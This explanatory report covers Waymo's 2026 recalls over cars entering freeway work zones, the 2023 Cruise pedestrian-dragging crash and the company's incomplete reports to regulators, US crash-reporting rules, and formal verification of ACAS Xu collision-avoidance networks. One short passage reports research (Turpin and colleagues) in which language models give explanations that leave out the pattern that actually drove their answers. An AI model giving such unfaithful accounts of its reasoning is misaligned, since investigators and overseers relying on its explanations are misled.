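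On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway work zone. The same thing happened five more times on April 19. Waymo reported these incidents to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On April 20, the company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it learns of closures and responds to them. The restriction applied only to Phoenix, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo stopped all freeway driving the next day.

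On June 8 Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a human driver. The company began installing new software on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the updates by June 29.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises the documents for a later recall, which list the next incidents. Cars entered closed lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6, and three more did so on November 9. Those three are apparently the ones that drove into a work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

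California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets too. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

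On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix at the end of November. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which one of its cars obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already finished updating the software for that fault on November 6.

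### What went wrong in the software

On the June form, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. It described the defect as the software failing to recognise the work zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Failing to recognize a work zone is the simpler of the two. Work zones don't always look the same, because crews move cones during a shift and leave gaps for their trucks. In Phoenix, the cars missed even the signs at the ramps, although road authorities had planned those closures.

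The second fault can occur even when the car has detected the cones. Driving software typically gives each possible path a penalty for its hazards and picks the path with the lowest. If staying in lane beside a merging truck has a penalty of 10 and slipping between two cones has a penalty of 6, the car drives into the closure, and better cameras would not change its choice. Waymo's engineers have to raise the penalty for entering the closure, but they can't make it infinite, because the car may need to swerve past a cone to avoid a crash, or a worker may wave it through.

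The account of Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, fits this explanation. He told The Washington Times (2026) that the Waymo "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". An earlier recall also involved Waymos that detected a danger and responded badly. When they detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on faster roads, they sometimes slowed down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

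The June remedy addressed both faults. The new software was better at recognising work zones and ranked them above other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might already be in a work zone, which limits the damage if the first two changes fail. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 miles an hour but only about 15 metres from 25. Waymo also changed its operations so that staff could identify planned closures earlier and give more remote help to cars that had entered one.

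Waymo attributes the autumn entries to unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal, but 11 entries in 40 days suggest that such circumstances are fairly common on freeways. The spring entries came at a similar pace, with 13 in 38 days. Without the freeway mileage for each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether the June remedy lowered the rate.

Several explanations are plausible. Waymo may have tuned the software too closely to the closures it had already seen. Its advance list of closures may have missed some that crews moved or set up at short notice. A later software release may have undone part of the fix. Or the newer cars may have behaved differently, since the November recall covers Waymo's sixth-generation system as well as the fifth.

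Records from the months between the two series of entries could help narrow down the cause. If no car entered a closure between June 25 and the end of September, chance alone could hardly explain the change in October, and Waymo should look for something new, such as a software release or a different kind of roadwork. If cars also entered closures during the summer, the June remedy probably never worked well enough.

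### How a software recall works

In a recall under American law, a manufacturer formally declares that a product has a safety defect and must remedy it, but the product doesn't have to be returned. With an ordinary car, the manufacturer writes to the owners, who have to take the car to a dealer, and some never do. Waymo owns all of its cars, so it installs the new software itself, which took two weeks in June.

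A manufacturer has five working days to tell NHTSA after deciding that a safety defect exists. Waymo decided on June 8, and NHTSA dates Waymo's report June 12. A manufacturer can file before it has a remedy and add the remedy later. In its letter acknowledging the flooded-road recall, NHTSA required an amended report describing the eventual fix. Waymo likewise filed a version of the June report on June 17 that promised better performance around work zones, then described the actual changes on July 2.

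By July 2, Waymo's cars had been back on freeways for a week. A manufacturer can install a software fix without NHTSA's approval, and the June recall did not require Waymo to prove to anyone outside the company that the fix worked. A recall creates a public record and a legal duty, but the first independent check on the fix may be how the cars drive after it is installed.

NHTSA can investigate whether a remedy was adequate, and it is doing so for another Waymo fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped for a school bus but sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo updated the software in late 2025. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars after more of them passed stopped school buses, and most of these violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal.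 Waymo has now had two faults reappear after a recall within a year, which suggests a weakness in how the company checks its fixes, not only in how its cars handle cones or buses.

### Closing freeways while there is no fix

The current remedy for the November freeway recall is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo has restricted operating conditions in this way before. To deal with flooded roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on the software.

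Such a restriction is faster than a repair, because Waymo can impose it within a day, before anyone understands the cause. It is also easy to enforce, because the routing software only has to leave freeways out of every trip. The car doesn't need to recognise a cone, so the restriction works even if the car's perception is as poor as it was in April.

But a restriction has to cover everywhere the fault could occur. In April Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix, although cars elsewhere had the same generation of driving system, and a month later seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area. The company must also be able to identify the restricted conditions in advance. It can find freeways on a map and heavy rain in a forecast, but it can't predict when a police officer will step into an intersection, which may be why Waymo needed a software fix for the fault involving police officers.

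Keeping cars off freeways also makes trips take longer, and the cars spend more time on streets with intersections, pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo has a good record on those streets, but its cars do injure people there, so moving a trip from a freeway to city streets may make it riskier.

Waymo imposed the May suspension itself and ended it 37 days later on its own judgement. The DMV's November order, however, keeps Waymo off California's freeways until the department agrees to its return, a check that the federal recall lacks.

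### What Waymo has to demonstrate

The order stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action works, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo had already changed the software in June, so evidence of another change should not be enough.

Engineers can start by feeding the sensor recordings from all 24 incidents into the new software and checking that it chooses another path. Once the car leaves its original path, the recording no longer matches what it would have seen, so a simulator has to generate the rest of the scene. Passing this test is necessary but proves little if engineers used the same 24 incidents to design the fix. The test would be more convincing if they kept some incidents back, or if the DMV chose test cases that Waymo's engineers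 had not seen.

A simulator can also create closures that no car has encountered. Testers could vary the spacing of the cones, the light, the rain, the position of the warning sign and the behaviour of nearby traffic. Five settings for each factor give 3,125 combinations. Simulated cones may be easier to recognise than dirty or fallen ones, so testers should check a sample of the results on a real road.

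Staged closures on a test track can do this without putting workers at risk. They can also separate the two faults in the June filing. In one set of trials, the car approaches a closure on an otherwise empty road, which tests whether the software recognizes it. In a second set, a truck merges beside the car just as it reaches the cones, which tests whether the software still gives the closure the right priority. A third set should place cones beside an open lane, because a car that reacts too readily to cones might stop in fast traffic.

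Testers should also start some trials with the car already inside the closure, to see whether it slows down, calls for help and gets out safely. They should test remote help separately, because a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds a remote worker might need to understand the scene.

A test of the new software should count closures rather than cars, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days. Suppose the fleet passed 100 closures a day in the autumn. Eleven entries in 40 days would then mean that cars entered about one closure in 364. By the 3/p rule, Waymo would need about 1,090 closures without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the new software does better than that. To show a tenfold improvement, it would need about 10,900.

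No test track can stage that many different closures, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation and driving past real closures with a person ready to take over. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing. California has a separate permit for tests with a safety driver, so Waymo can presumably still collect this evidence in the state. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) notes that Waymo already expands in stages, with closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. A return to freeways could follow the same stages, each requiring a set number of closures passed cleanly.

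Waymo would then have to repeat the replays and simulations after every software update, and separately for the fifth- and sixth-generation systems. An update meant to smooth lane changes could unintentionally change how the software weighs a merging truck against a row of cones. Computers can rerun thousands of simulated closures overnight, but track trials are slower, so it would be reasonable to repeat only a sample of them.

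### Does a good average excuse a recurring fault?

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets. Some people therefore see the entries into freeway work zones as a small flaw in a service that saves lives, while others see them as a reason to stop.

The case for patience draws on *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND simulated two policies. One allows driverless cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other only when they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they simulated, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Even a small advantage adds up over billions of miles, and the cars improve faster once they are on the road. On this view, a regulator who reacts to each visible mistake protects the few people it might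 hurt but overlooks the larger number whom human drivers will kill in the meantime, whose deaths attract less attention.

Philip Koopman and others hold that a good average safety record does not excuse a known, recurring hazard. An average does not show who bears the risk. Driverless cars may benefit passengers overall while making road workers less safe, since those workers stand behind a row of cones and rely on drivers to respect it. Waymo had also known about this fault since April, so it cannot be excused as undiscovered. Police would not let a driver keep crossing cones because that driver rarely crashes elsewhere, and recall law still requires a carmaker with an excellent crash record to fix faulty brakes.

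The argument for patience is weaker here because it assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers, which Waymo has shown only for streets other than freeways. Its city record doesn't show that the cars are safer on freeways too, because the skills that prevent collisions at intersections are different from those that failed in the work zones.

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn entries. That is reassuring, but so few entries show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 24% of entries lead to a collision. The June filing mentions no collisions in the 13 spring entries either. If all 24 were collision-free, the limit falls to about 12%, or one collision in every eight or nine entries.

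As a rough calculation, suppose the freeway ban moves a million miles of travel a week from Waymos to human drivers, who kill 1.09 people per 100 million miles, the national average. Even if Waymos never killed anyone in ordinary freeway driving, the ban would lead to only about one extra death every 92 weeks. The autumn entries into work zones came at a rate of nearly two a week, or about 180 every 92 weeks. Keeping the cars on freeways would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about one entry in 180 killed someone. The true share is unknown, but one in 180 seems plausible with workers on foot and cars at freeway speed. Driving also helps the cars improve, a longer-term benefit that Kalra and Groves stress and this calculation leaves out. Waymo can get some of that benefit from tests with a safety driver.

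Taking the whole fleet off the road would also stop Waymo's city service. That service covers more than four million miles a week, with about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, so it prevents roughly 12 injury crashes a week if its passengers would otherwise travel in human-driven cars. A regulator who stopped it over a freeway fault would make the mistake that Kalra and Groves warn about. California's order avoids that mistake by barring Waymo only from the roads where the fault occurs, which seems right on either view.

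Such a compromise would be harder for the school-bus violations, because they happen on the city streets where Waymo's record is strongest and maps don't show where a bus will stop next. Waymo could keep its cars away from school routes in the morning and afternoon, but this would considerably limit the service. If NHTSA finds that the remedy failed and Waymo has no better one, the agency will have to weigh a known danger to children against the injuries the service otherwise prevents.

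## The 2023 Cruise crash and the need to explain what a car did

Waymo's recall filings contain little about why its cars drove into closed lanes. Much more is public about an earlier crash involving a car from Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

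Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes of the crash. Cruise released both reports in January 2024, with parts of Exponent's blacked out (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merges the reports' timelines and disputes some of their conclusions.

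### The crash, second by second

At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car, with nobody aboard, and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on Cyril Magnin Street, where the street meets Market Street. After the light turned green, the pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below are measured from when the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
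|---|---|
| −38.3 | The Cruise car's lidar detects the pedestrian, and the software correctly classifies and tracks her |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk; the Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's; the Cruise car has reached 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
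| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is 21.5 feet from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | At 19.1 mph, the Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
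| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

### Why the car moved again

The Cruise car tracked the pedestrian well until the Nissan hit her. By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But its planning software checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route, so it did not treat a collision in the next lane as a danger. As she tumbled over the Nissan, the software recognised her only intermittently. When the Cruise car finally braked, it was responding to "occupied space" ahead and had no stable track of a person.

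The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision and to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It determined where the impact had occurred from the pedestrian's last tracked position. By then she was so close that the lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

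The software had the wrong position for the pedestrian, and better recognition of people would not have been enough to prevent the dragging. When choosing its response, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so Exponent concludes that the unstable classification did not contribute to the second movement.

A map error also contributed. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to take it, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position and the car drove on. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

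Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise had also faced criticism for cars that stalled and blocked streets, and Koopman thinks this may have influenced the design. But the rule was safe only if the car could move without hurting anyone, which is least certain just after a collision. Moving with a person underneath can kill them, which is far worse than holding up traffic for a minute. The rule also relied on the same tracking that had just failed.

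Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the name overstates how safe the state is. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath, and that if this is unclear, the car should wait for a remote worker. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had started moving again in less than two.

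The car stopped early only because the pedestrian's body resisted its movement, one wheel spun, and the software responded as it would to a mechanical fault. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent calls this second stop "immediate", but Koopman points out that the stopping mode it used slows the car gradually. The timeline supports him. Stopping from 7.7 mph in three seconds takes an average deceleration of about 0.12 g, compared with the 0.44 g that Exponent measured after the first impact.

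### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

Exponent concludes that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. But it also calculates that the car would have avoided any contact by braking 0.78 seconds before it hit her, just as she landed in the lane. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that point, so a computer programmed to brake in response to the first collision would have had plenty of time.

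A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent assumes that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have braked in time, and some would not have noticed the first collision.

The Cruise car also had less room because it had gained 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds when she was crossing its lane. It sped up because a neural network predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman notes that California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A cautious driver slows down partly because predictions can be wrong. The network correctly predicted that she would leave the lane, but it didn't account for the possibility that she would come back.

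Koopman also accuses Exponent of changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts that the car could speed up towards a pedestrian because its computer had made a precise prediction, but excuses the car's late braking because a human would have braked late too. Some Cruise staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to keep track of someone in such a crash. That may explain why they had not designed for it, but other road users will keep causing strange crashes, and a driverless car has no driver to improvise.

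### What Cruise knew and what it disclosed

Some people working for Cruise had evidence of the dragging almost at once. According to interview notes, one remote worker saw the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. But the remote team reported a "minor collision", and Cruise did not raise the crash to its highest severity level for two hours. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise did.

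At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in a group chat that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees had heard this before Cruise met regulators later that morning. At 6:28 a.m. the employees received a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the whole sequence.

Cruise planned to play the video at the meetings and wait for questions. The second movement was described as the "biggest issue" in notes from a preparatory meeting, but nobody raised it with NHTSA, and connection problems cut off the end of the video. California's DMV maintains that the footage it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise staff who attended remember playing the full version, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. City officials saw the video uninterrupted that afternoon and asked about the dragging. Hours after its senior communications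 staff knew otherwise, Cruise was still telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact.

The omission in the written reports was worse, because no connection problem could explain it. On its form, NHTSA asked for details from before, during and after the crash. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video on October 3, but left the dragging out of both the report it filed that day and its ten-day report, in which it claimed there was nothing to update. A paralegal had prepared both reports with little supervision. Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on November 3.

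On October 3, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere within days, and on November 2 it recalled 950 cars to install software that would have kept the car still. The chief executive resigned, and in December the company cut 24% of its staff.

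Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. It had interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but none of the regulators. Its finding on intent is hard to reconcile with Cruise's later admission. In November 2024 the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years.

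Cruise had already agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reports that Cruise also paid $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. The three penalties total about $2.1 million. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) cites a news report that the pedestrian received more than $8 million.

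In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, which had never resumed driverless rides. GM cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. It did not cite the crash as a reason, though the crash had delayed Cruise by more than a year.

### What an investigator needs from the car

Exponent could explain this crash because the car had recorded what its software computed as well as what its cameras saw.

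Investigators first need sensor logs, which show what the sensors could detect. In this case, the pedestrian's legs were visible to a left-hand camera until the car came to rest. The logs need synchronised clocks because a car at 19 mph covers about 85 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a small timing error could change whether a person appears to be in front of the bumper or beside it.

They also need a record of the software's estimate of its surroundings at each moment. Comparing this estimate with the sensor logs showed that the software had put the pedestrian in the wrong place. A record of the action the software chose then shows whether the fault lay in the estimate or in the response. In this crash, the software followed its rule for a side collision, so the rule's code didn't need fixing, although engineers could still question whether the rule was wise.

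Investigators need to know the software version because they may want to rerun the crash with the exact neural networks, settings and map that the car was using. A later release might respond differently. In the rerun, investigators can change one thing at a time. If the car stays still when they correct only the pedestrian's position, and also when they correct only the map, then both errors were necessary for the dragging.

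Finally, they need to know what remote workers saw, when they saw it and what they could do. This was the weakest part of the Cruise record. Cruise did not interview its remote workers until more than a week after the crash, and neither of the two who had described the movement spoke to Quinn Emanuel. One of them recalled seeing the pedestrian on the Cruise car's hood, but according to Exponent's video analysis, she was face down on the road before the impact. Time-stamped video is usually better evidence than memory, but Koopman accepts the remote worker's version, and outsiders cannot easily check it against the redacted report. Koopman also found no mention of a systematic effort to preserve communication logs or the vehicle's configuration.

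### Why the car's own explanation would not be enough

If the Cruise car had carried a language model to explain its actions, the model might have produced the explanation "side collision detected, pulling over". This would have described the software's state accurately but the crash incorrectly. An investigator with no other evidence would have looked for damage on the side of the car.

A model's explanation can also be wrong about the model itself, because the explanation is another generated output and may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

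Heat maps, which engineers often use to show which parts of an image influenced a neural network, can mislead in a similar way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned values with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same heat maps. Those maps mostly traced the outlines in the image and revealed little about what the network had learned. Even an accurate heat map could mislead an investigator of the Cruise crash. Three seconds before the impact, when the network was tracking the pedestrian, the map might have highlighted her clearly without showing that the planning software was not considering what would happen if the Nissan hit her.

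Rerunning the software with one change gives stronger evidence because it tests what the system does. However, an edited scene may look unlike anything in the training data, and a result from one crash may not apply to another.

Cruise's logs show that the network predicted a clear lane, but not which features of the scene led to that prediction. Investigators can often recommend a fix without knowing this. Slowing down for people in crosswalks and checking under the car before moving would both have helped, whatever the reason for the prediction.

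### What American rules require

NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers crashes while an automated driving system is switched on or within 30 seconds of its use. At the time of the Cruise crash, companies had to report a serious crash within one day and update the report on the tenth. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, gives companies five days to report a crash involving a driverless car if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deploys, or a truck tows a vehicle away. Companies report less serious crashes monthly if they meet the damage rules. The order runs until April 2028.

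Companies no longer file a ten-day update and must instead report important new information by the 15th of the following month. For a crash on October 2, the first report would be due on October 7, but a company that learned on October 8 that its car had dragged someone could wait until November 15 to report it. The longer deadline for the first report may make some reports more accurate. It would not have helped with Cruise, which knew about the dragging within seven hours and still left it out of two reports.

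The order requires companies to describe the crash but not to submit recordings. They must state whether data are available, and NHTSA can demand the data if it investigates. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written description of the crash. The insurers' study of Waymo's crashes would have been impossible if Waymo had kept its descriptions confidential.

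Rules on recording are also incomplete. Federal standards for event data recorders, which store basic facts such as speed and braking, do not require carmakers to install them and do not cover what driving software detected or decided. California law requires driverless cars to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but sets no minimum for the time after it, when the dragging happened. The DMV's request to Cruise was much broader, covering nine camera views from 60 seconds before contact until police told the remote worker to disable the car.

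Even with full access, investigators depend on the manufacturer to interpret the data. Exponent relied on Cruise's software to view the logs and on Cruise's engineers to explain them, and it could not guarantee that the material was complete. The published report omits the software version and much of the collision-response logic. A standard log format would let another laboratory repeat at least part of the analysis, though replaying the crash would still require the company's software.

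NHTSA could have learned more about such changes from a voluntary safety and transparency programme it had proposed, but it withdrew the proposal in 2026, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The consent order with Cruise went further than the general rules. Every 90 days the company had to report its mileage by postcode, significant software updates, known traffic violations and the measures it used to judge safety. If every operator filed such reports, NHTSA could check whether a fault returned after a particular update. Only Cruise agreed to do so, less than three months before GM gave up on the robotaxi business.

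## Formal proofs for a drone's collision-avoidance network

Exponent could only work out what the Cruise car's software had done after the car had hurt someone. If a neural network is small enough, engineers can sometimes prove beforehand how it will behave for every input in a given range, including untested inputs. Researchers have tried many of their proof methods on one set of small networks that compute when a drone should turn to avoid another aircraft.

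### From sensor readings to a turn

The networks come from work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu calculates whether the drone should turn away from another aircraft, called the intruder. It has five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

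The designers calculated the best advisories in advance and stored the results in a lookup table. The table holds a score for each advisory at each point on a large grid of possible encounters, based on both the risk of a collision and the disruption of a needless alert. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid left 120 million encounters with five scores each, which still required over 2 gigabytes. That is too much for the older computers certified for aircraft, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

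Julian and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to approximate the scores. One large network gave the same advisory as the table at 98% of the grid points, but took 50 times as long to run. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Together, these networks take up less than 3 megabytes and run slightly faster than the table. They then simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no safe gap in height. The rate was 1.45 per 10,000 encounters with the final networks and 1.47 with the table.

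The networks are a research prototype, and ACAS Xu still uses tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes shrinking the tables with diagrams of yes-or-no tests instead of neural networks.

One encounter shows how the networks produce an advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, print it second by second. At the sixth step, the inputs are:

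| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 53,264 feet (about 10 miles) |
| Direction of the intruder | 45° to the left of the drone's nose |
| Intruder's heading, relative to the drone's | 91° to the right |
| Drone's speed | 964 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 1,198 feet per second |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 70 seconds |
| Previous advisory | Clear of conflict |

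The intruder is ahead on the left and will cross the drone's path. The software uses the last two inputs to choose one of the 45 networks, in this case the one for "clear of conflict" and 60 seconds, and feeds the other five inputs into it. Each of the 50 neurons in the first layer multiplies the five inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Five more layers of 50 neurons do the same with the previous layer's results. A final step combines the last 50 numbers into five scores, one for each advisory.

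"Weak right" has the best score here, so the drone begins to turn right at 1.5 degrees per second. A second later, the software repeats the calculation with new sensor readings. It uses a different network this time because the previous advisory is now "weak right".

### What it means to prove a property

A proof covers every combination of inputs within stated limits, while testing a network on even a million encounters leaves some combinations untested, because distances, angles and speeds vary continuously. The proof needs a property, which is a precise statement of what the network should output for those inputs.

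Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. One concerns an intruder directly ahead that is flying towards the drone. In their version of the networks, the lowest score marks the best advisory. With distance $\rho$ in feet, the intruder's direction $\theta$ and relative heading $\psi$ in radians, speeds in feet per second, and $S$ for a score, the property is:

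$$\left.\begin{aligned}v_{\text{int}} &\ge 960\\ v_{\text{own}} &\ge 980\\ |\theta| &\le 0.06\\ \psi &\ge 3.10\\ \rho &\in [1500,\, 1800]\end{aligned}\right\} \;\Longrightarrow\; S_{\text{clear}} > \min\left(S_{\text{weak left}},\, S_{\text{weak right}},\, S_{\text{strong left}},\, S_{\text{strong right}}\right)$$

If the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3 degrees of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction at high speed, at least one of the turns must score better than "clear of conflict".

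A verification tool looks for a counterexample, an input that meets all the conditions on the left but for which "clear of conflict" scores best. If the tool finds one, the property is false, and engineers can run the network on that input to see the failure. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

### Why neurons split the problem into cases

The search is difficult because each neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, $\max(0, x)$, a step engineers call a rectified linear unit or ReLU. If the network only multiplied and added, the search would be a linear problem, which engineers could solve efficiently with the simplex method, known since the 1940s. With a ReLU, a neuron is either on and passes its number along unchanged, or off and outputs zero.

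Consider a network with one input $x$ and two neurons. The first calculates $\max(0, x)$, the second calculates $\max(0, -x)$, and the output $y$ is their sum. Suppose engineers want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. Two neurons with two states each give four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | $x$ | 1 |
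| Off | On | −1 to 0 | $-x$ | 1 |
| On | On | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network is linear within each case, so the simplex method can find the largest output. This maximum is at most 1 in every case, which proves the property. But each additional neuron doubles the number of cases, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

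Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, extends the simplex method so that it rarely has to split the problem into cases. It treats a neuron's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the neuron's function. Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on the two-neuron network above by checking whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5.

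Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The neurons' results must add up to the output, so Reluplex also raises the first neuron's result to 0.5. That neuron now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the number going in to 0.5. That number must equal the input $x$, so $x$ becomes 0.5 too. The second neuron then has −0.5 going in and 0 coming out, which satisfies the ReLU rule. Every rule now holds, so Reluplex has found an answer, $x = 0.5$, without checking any of the four cases separately.

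On larger networks such repairs can repeat indefinitely, so Reluplex splits a neuron into its on and off cases after five repairs. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. In the demonstration, the input lies between 0 and 1, so the second neuron never receives a positive number and its "on" case adds nothing. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of all the others. The worst-case running time is still exponential. Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network.

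### The properties that held and those that failed

Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it, taking about 11 minutes per network and 52,080 splits in total. It also proved that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the drone is catching up with a slower aircraft directly ahead, and that one network always advises a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. A property about the score for a distant, slow intruder took nearly 110 hours, and Reluplex still ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. Reluplex also did not determine whether one network ever advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height.

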